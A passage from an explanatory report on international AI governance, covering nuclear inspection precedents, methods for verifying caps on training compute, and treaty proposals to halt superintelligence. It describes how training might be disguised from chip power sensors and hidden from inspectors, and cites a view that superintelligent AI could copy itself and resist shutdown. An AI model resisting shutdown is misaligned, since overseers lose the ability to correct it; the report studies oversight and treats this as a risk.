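Governments built the bomb, while companies are building frontier AI. Participants in the February meeting put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build the bomb, at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. A related objection, made in an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), is that AI development spans tens of firms and countries, so governments should agree on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock the technology down.

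Private ownership of AI is a less serious obstacle to international oversight than it seems. Electricity companies run many of the world's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA oversees them through their governments. An AI treaty could likewise make each state responsible for its companies, as Trager and colleagues propose, though the companies would lobby against the necessary laws.

The bigger mismatch is which countries face inspection. IAEA safeguards exist mainly to stop states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. They apply only lightly to the five recognised nuclear powers, whose warheads the agency does not count. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China because they are ahead in AI. The closer precedent is the series of US-Russian treaties under which two rivals inspected each other's nuclear forces. Baker (2023) studied how such agreements succeeded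 and failed, and concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than what inspectors have already managed under nuclear treaties, provided that states focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

### What inspectors achieved in Iran, Syria and Russia

Akash Wasil judges the nuclear model by its record. Wasil examines the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA. Members can ask the OPCW to make a "challenge inspection" of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies*, a longer study by Wasil and colleagues, also covers New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty.

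| Case | What happened | Time to a formal response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's nuclear programme | An opposition group exposed secret work in 2002, and inspectors then found a breach | About 4 years, to a Security Council referral in 2006 | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal; the US left it in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Syria kept using them after it joined the ban in 2013 | About 8 years, to the loss of its OPCW privileges in April 2021 | Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council |
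| Russia's chemical weapons | The US determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used them against Ukrainian troops | No official OPCW inspection by late 2024 | Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, and the US imposed sanctions |
| New START | Russia halted inspections in August 2022 | About 5 months, to a formal US accusation | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty has since expired |

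Inspectors failed to detect Iran's secret nuclear work, and the first tip about it came from a group that wanted to overthrow the regime. Without inspectors to check the claim, other governments would have had to decide for themselves whether to believe the group.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and still ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. This is the best evidence in the study for having an inspectorate at all.

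Being caught had very different consequences in each case. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then passed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Syria had a protector with a veto on the Council. Russia has its own veto, and the OPCW judged the evidence against it "insufficiently substantiated" without making an official inspection. The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI agency that could only refer offenders to the Security Council would have the least power over the two countries that matter most in advanced AI.

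Wasil thinks a treaty could still be worthwhile despite these failures. States' interests shift and every agreement eventually weakens, Wasil argues, so the aim should be to gain time. A treaty that lasted 10, 30 or 50 years would give researchers that long to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Even 10 years is optimistic compared with the Iran deal, which kept all its members for only about two years after it took effect.

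### Iran since the bombing

In June 2025, while Israel and the United States were bombing Iran, Brundage drew the harsher lesson that good information does not settle how governments should deal with a state that won't follow the rules. He thinks an AI inspectorate would need access to sites and a reputation for neutral expertise. The IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings on Iran, but war still broke out.

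Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran was enriching but could not easily establish whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the US and Israel apparently disagreed about this. An AI agency might be able to track the ten largest data centres but have much more trouble tracking the largest hundred or thousand. It might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

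Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. He thinks it plausible that the 2015 deal with Iran would have prevented the crisis if it had survived, because it aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb and so left time to negotiate.

The following months exposed another weakness, which is that war can end inspections. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and by November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law its parliament had passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

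Inspectors then regained some access, and by November 2025 the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the sites that the bombing had spared. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors would return. They had not reached the bombed sites by mid-November. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

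Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the "significant quantity" whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect within a month. By November 2026, the agency had been unable to check any of the stockpile for 17 months, and it told its members that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

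On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) dates the board's finding that Iran was in breach to June 2025, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026 and links it to the refusal of access after the strikes. Both sources expect little from the Council, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any penalty.

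Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance, and its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections at sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV (*Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026).

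Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose another idea taken from the nuclear age, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one country from seizing a decisive lead. A government that expects such attacks has good reason to hide its data centres from inspectors. Anyone who wants both inspections and threats of sabotage would have to explain why states would keep declaring their sites.

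### How researchers use the analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, examines what scholars learn from the nuclear comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that was mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons, which left 43. Her search favours authors who think the comparison deserves study, so the paper shows how scholars use it but provides little evidence of how many experts accept it.

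Some of the 43 works study the first years of nuclear technology, and others study rivalry between states, international institutions or safety regulation within one country. The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. They borrow tested practices such as incident reporting, rules on who pays for accidents, and the requirement that an operator show in advance that its risks are below a set limit. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, and several propose combining functions from different organisations.

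Hatz finds three main uses for the analogy. First, deterrence theory gives scholars a precise vocabulary for rivalry between states. Second, past failures serve as warnings. Ord (2022) notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and infers that AI developers should not delay safety work in the belief that a secret lead will give them time for it later. Third, the radical plans of the 1940s make similarly ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons, and Hatz concludes that even learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

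That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify copying the IAEA. Copying it would require AI and nuclear technology to be alike in the ways that inspectors depend on. They are alike enough for a treaty that limits the largest training runs, because those runs need scarce chips in large buildings. Even for such a treaty, the US-Russian nuclear treaties are a better guide than the IAEA to how two leading rivals might inspect each other.

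For models already in wide use, the nuclear comparison is misleading, and its critics offer better precedents. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases with audits and risk assessments, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration handles medicines, and an international body that draws on the IPCC. Horowitz and Kahn also name the drug regulator, along with ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union. These organisations help manage technologies that almost every country is allowed to have, but none has ever had to stop two great powers from racing to build something that both believe could decide which of them dominates the other.

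## Could inspectors tell whether a country is keeping the rules?

To check that a country is keeping to a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors would have to verify the work its data centres declare and look for work that hasn't been declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, divides each job in two. For declared work, inspectors must find out whether the description is true and whether the rules allow what it describes. For undeclared work, they must find out whether a known data centre is running something extra and whether a hidden one exists. A state that intends to cheat will choose whichever check inspectors do worst, so doing three well is worth little if they fail at the fourth.

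### Why large training runs are easier to find

The earlier figure of 29 days for 1,000 chips to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP assumes that each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as the unit for counting AI chips. It also assumes that the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Together, 16 of these chips would do 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and need about five years to reach the same total.

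A government in a hurry would therefore want thousands of chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how sites of different sizes would look from outside. The table combines those descriptions with the calculation above.

| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers beside a fairly small building |
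| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 9–10 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | About 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive |

These times are approximate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s could do 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. That implies about two and a half times as much useful work per chip as in the calculation above, probably because the paper assumes less precise arithmetic, which is faster. At that rate, the five years would shrink to about two.

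Inspectors can identify a large site by its cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, which puts it well within the smaller group. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

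Inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need the local utility's help to get electricity records. Even with those records, a steady 10 MW load could as easily be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine as an AI data center.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

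### How better algorithms lower the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a yearly reduction of two to six times, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from three to 60 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on one scale. They found faster improvement than earlier studies had, but their results were broadly consistent with those studies.

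Even if the computation needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, the table above would soon be out of date. A capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years, and the 16 chips that now need five years would need 67 days. If the reduction were 60-fold a year, they would need only a month after one year. If the treaty lowered its threshold to match the threefold rate, inspectors who now have to find a site with 1,000 chips would have to find one with 37 after three years.

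Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would.

There is some evidence that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training: the switch to transformers from an older design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, a secret project with a few chips would gain less from modern algorithms than the averages imply. The result rests partly on extrapolation, so basing a treaty on it would be risky.

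The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the newest models are getting harder to build in secret, while older capabilities are getting easier to develop secretly. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors probably cannot keep any capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely. They propose that inspectors monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn what new models can do and can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

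### The methods and their readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Baker and colleagues also assess methods that depend on people. The table draws on both sources and on laboratory tests from late 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records and a chip register | Who owns which chips | Analysts can already use trade data; a full register needs engineering work |
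| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Ready for rough detection |
| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
| Power sensors attached to chips | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on single chips |
| Taps on network cables | What data the chips exchange | Designed |
| Security features inside chips | What code ran and how much computing it did | Basic versions on sale; versions fit for a treaty need years of research |
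| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records are true | Needs research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records and plans | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

A chip register would track each advanced chip from the factory until somebody certified its destruction. This is practical for new chips, since the register could use the records of TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need.

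Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those, or 10,000 chips, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days.

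An owner could also move chips after registering them. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This check would reveal that a chip had moved to another continent, but not that it had moved to a nearby building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

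Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register without any new technology. They cannot tell by looking at a rack of running chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The owner could switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a reliable last resort. However, switching the chips off also stops all the permitted work, which is the main reason to develop ways of checking chips while they run.

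### Checking what the chips are doing

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a chip's electricity use shows what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and while it did 25 kinds of non-AI work. In tests on models it had not analyzed before, their software told training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy.

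They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The final version of the software caught at least 98% of the disguised recordings. However, one disguise had often worked until they added a rule designed to detect it, and a real cheat would not tell inspectors which disguise to look for.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. The method therefore works without predicting how training would be disguised. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Its weak point is the baseline recording the software learns from. If inspectors leave out a kind of declared work, the software may raise constant false alarms, and if the operator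 corrupts the recording, it may silently miss training. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off.

These are good results for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate. A working system would have to combine readings from many chips. That may be easier than it sounds, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but neither experiment tested it.

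Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so tapping the cables between them could reveal more than measuring their power use would. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture this traffic for later checks, but gives only a schematic design. Harack and colleagues, at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, think companies might build such devices in as little as several months. The devices can be made with older manufacturing methods, which both sides could supervise. The cost and difficulty of fitting them to every large data centre are still unknown.

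Features built into the chip could make checks more exact. The H100 chip can already run a program in a protected area and sign a report of what it ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, so it cannot be used for any frontier training run. No one has built a working prototype of an operation counter secure enough for a treaty. By one estimate, developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

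Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to trust that a feature designed by Nvidia had no hidden purpose, and the United States would have to trust the same of one designed by Huawei.

Inspectors could also test a developer's records. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and check whether the result matched. If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 45 of them would give a 90% chance of catching at least one, which matches the IAEA's stricter sampling plans. Inspectors would also compare the computing in all the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in that time. Researchers have published the basic method, but making it withstand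 a determined cheat is still a research problem.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Governments could set up interviews and protected whistleblower channels without waiting for any of this technology. People can also reveal what a project is for, which no sensor can detect, and a tip first exposed Iran's secret nuclear work.

Baker and colleagues think a full set of such methods could in principle verify a treaty by itself, but they acknowledge that its effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Their caution seems right, because a state planning to cheat would choose its staff for loyalty. These methods work best against the largest projects, which employ the most people, and satellites also find those projects most easily.

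Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research but think that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some of whose researchers wrote the draft superintelligence agreement.

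The two views differ mainly in how much intrusion they assume. Inspections could begin with existing tools if governments let foreign inspectors stay in their data centres and switched off whatever the inspectors could not check. Few governments would accept those terms unless they were already very frightened.

### Inspection and secrecy

To check a training run thoroughly, inspectors would want the code, the data and the finished weights. Those are also what a rival would most like to steal. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

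A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments may find that precedent less reassuring since the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect. Equipment at the developer's own site would first produce a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of work, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but can later be used to check that it hasn't been changed. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the centre. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code and run the other side's secret tests on it. Each side would learn the result, such as a pass or fail, without seeing the other's secrets.

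This centre exists only as a design. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried part of the idea with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, running confidential safety tests that used security features of existing chips. But all the participants wanted the trial to succeed, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break current versions of these features.

Military sites are harder to inspect because a government may keep foreigners out of a base whether or not it contains AI chips. Barnett notes that a government could likewise refuse access to a classified research programme. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, which they could start doing now. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while inspectors continued to monitor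 them. Until somebody makes this work, each side would have to accept some uncertainty about the other's armed forces.

### Capability that needs little training compute

A cap on training compute does not limit every way of making a model more capable. After the main training run, developers can improve a model with a much smaller amount of further training, known as post-training. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model work longer on each question.

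The draft agreement deals with post-training by setting a separate, lower cap for it. This approach has some experimental support. Gargiulo and Kulp included a light form of post-training in their recordings and could usually identify it from their sensor's readings, though this result, like their others, comes from one chip.

Letting a model work longer involves no training, so a sensor designed to detect training would miss it. Barnett suggests that reaching a dangerous level of capability this way may take so much computing that only large data centres, already under inspection, could do it. If that is wrong, inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as how developers train them. They might confirm that chips run only approved models, or look for forbidden tasks such as weapons work. Barnett warns that containing a dangerous model in this way could be prohibitively difficult.

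Research is even harder to monitor, because a few people with modest equipment may find a better algorithm, and satellites can't detect that kind of work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which could be evidence of banned research.

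The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project might attract attention. But the plan is untested. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and interviewing people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

### Models that are already public

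By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They released the weights of many of these models, and nobody can take those weights back. Even if a company had deleted every copy of an unreleased model, it would struggle to prove this to a foreign government.

A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on just a few, as Barnett points out, and satellites and power records cannot detect so few. The draft agreement accepts that people will keep using models already released and tries only to prevent large modifications to them. Preventing these would rely on the same chip monitoring as the agreement's other limits, which would miss modifications small enough to make on a few unregistered chips.

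None of these proposals includes a way to reverse a release. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even though researchers cannot reliably predict which training run would produce one.

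## What kind of body could stop the building of superintelligence?

Some researchers conclude that states should stop large training runs altogether, because nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model or tell beforehand which run will produce one. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI, which first came out in November 2025, with a conference version in July 2026. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which might take decades.

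The plan starts from a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and his co-authors think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

### Two governments in charge

Every state could join the agreement, but it would be run by an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China. The council could take new decisions only if both countries agreed. It would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would coordinate chip tracking, checks on how chips are used and limits on research. If the Director-General changed a limit in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

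Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these rough 2025 estimates, a halt lasting decades would have to cover every country. Members of the coalition could buy and use AI chips under supervision and would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

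Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership. The plan proposes a solution modeled on nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

A council of two governments could act quickly, but it might also protect its own members. The council approves challenge inspections, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory. To compensate, the plan lets each country gather its own intelligence on the other and puts inspectors from both countries wherever monitored training takes place.

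### What the agreement would ban and allow

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must first approve it in writing |
| Small training runs | Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
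| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |

The ban on new models would start below the scale that developers had already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for an open model, gpt-oss-120B. A 1922 naval treaty is a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, since it made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a figure they expected to be safe with the algorithms of 2025.

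To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, estimate the total FLOP, and use only methods on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely. Each government would update its chip register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and ensure that any destruction of chips was supervised. The council could also cap yearly chip production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

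The most unusual part is a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and his co-authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Better algorithms would eventually let people do dangerous training on home computers, and they do not want anyone to monitor those computers. A new kind of AI that needed few chips could also make the training limits useless.

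People could keep using existing models. The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, unless the United States or China objected.

### How the halt could end

The plan has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue what people intend, had solved problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously would also have to be in place. Political leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other was ready to lift them.

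Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he expects a ban to lead to an official institution that builds it under the control of governments, which already have armies and police. He calls this the worst possible way to build it. The MIRI plan ends with something like the institution he fears, but only after years of alignment research on weaker systems. That answers part of his objection, but success with weaker systems might not carry over to much stronger ones, and MIRI's own researchers are among those who doubt that it would do so easily.

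Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and benefits from more capable AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

The MIRI authors' technical reservation has become more serious since they wrote. They believed that the agreement would work if states adopted it immediately, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reason,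 which is to prevent the tightest loop of models improving their successors. Waiting would have little point if the models could not help with that research. An agreement signed now would therefore have to control what people do with existing models as well as what they train, and the MIRI authors expected such controls to be more invasive.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, would give many more countries a say. It uses the same training limits but puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge of them. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

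Article III of that draft divides the agency's work among three organs. Each member state would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year. The conference would set overall policy, adopt the budget, consider breaches of the treaty and elect ten members of an Executive Council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

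The Executive Council would approve challenge inspections by majority vote. It would appoint or dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, which the draft also requires for exemptions from the training limits. A Technical Secretariat under the Director-General would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The secretariat could propose new technical rules and, in an emergency, change the limits for 30 days. After that the council would have 24 hours to look for a consensus before it voted.

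The permanent members would have seats but no veto. A quorum is ten of the fifteen members, so if only ten attended, six votes could confirm an emergency limit that both the United States and China opposed. Superpowers would therefore find the agency harder to obstruct than the two-member council, and would have more reason to stay out of it.

The two texts also differ on whether a developer could start training without explicit approval. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to a request to train a model in the monitored range, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. Under the MIRI agreement, training could not start until inspectors from both countries had signed.

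### What would trigger a halt

Andrea Miotti proposed a similar limit two years before MIRI did, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would set a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10<sup>21</sup>, above which developers would have to follow safety rules. States would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year and expect to lower it as algorithms improved. They would also rehearse emergency measures, such as stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model.

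The treaty does not create an agency and only commits governments to negotiate one. Until that agency exists, governments would enforce the cap themselves and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The ban is broader than MIRI's because it covers the possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development. Few such systems existed in 2023, but today the ban would require people to stop using many ordinary AI products.

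In late 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory instead proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an essay in TIME. Development would continue until AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would then halt any training that might be unsafe. A developer could still proceed if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

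| Proposal | What triggers action | Who acts | What would allow development to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | A planned training run above the FLOP limits | The US and China, through the coalition | A record of success in alignment, plus other controls |
| International Superintelligence Agency | The same limits | The agency and its members | An exemption by two-thirds of the council, or a change in the limits |
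| Compute cap, 2023 | A system above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | National governments, later an agency | Compelling evidence that the agency can build such AI safely |
| Conditional treaty, 2024 | The institutes' judgement that loss of control is too close | Governments that signed | Proof that a model's risk is very low |

The conditional treaty would be less burdensome if the danger is far off, but it depends on someone recognising the danger in time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to estimate risk from the ability to restrain development. The conditional treaty needs both to work well, while a fixed cap needs only the second. The figure of 0.002% a year, or one failure in 50,000 years of operation, comes from nuclear reactors. Engineers have studied reactors for decades, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the odds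 for a new AI model.

The institutes also lack the necessary powers. Britain's can examine a company's models only if the company agrees, as Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026).

### The calls for prohibition in 2026

Browne wrote that article when he retired from the House of Lords, after a career spent partly on nuclear disarmament. He recalls that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely and went ahead. He argues that leading AI scientists have done no such reassuring calculation and warn that they know of no way to control AI more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon remains a tool, whereas a superintelligent system could improve and copy itself and resist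 being shut down.

He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. The law would matter mainly as an example to others, because if an American halt would gain only six months, a British one would gain less.

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, would start with the United States. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that research on controlling AI is falling behind the growth in its abilities, and that even if one company solved the problem, another could build an uncontrolled system. Treaty members would each enforce a ban at home, check on one another, and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty. He thinks states must act soon because monitoring relies on the large industrial effort that advanced AI now takes. Within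 a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might make it possible to build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to monitor.

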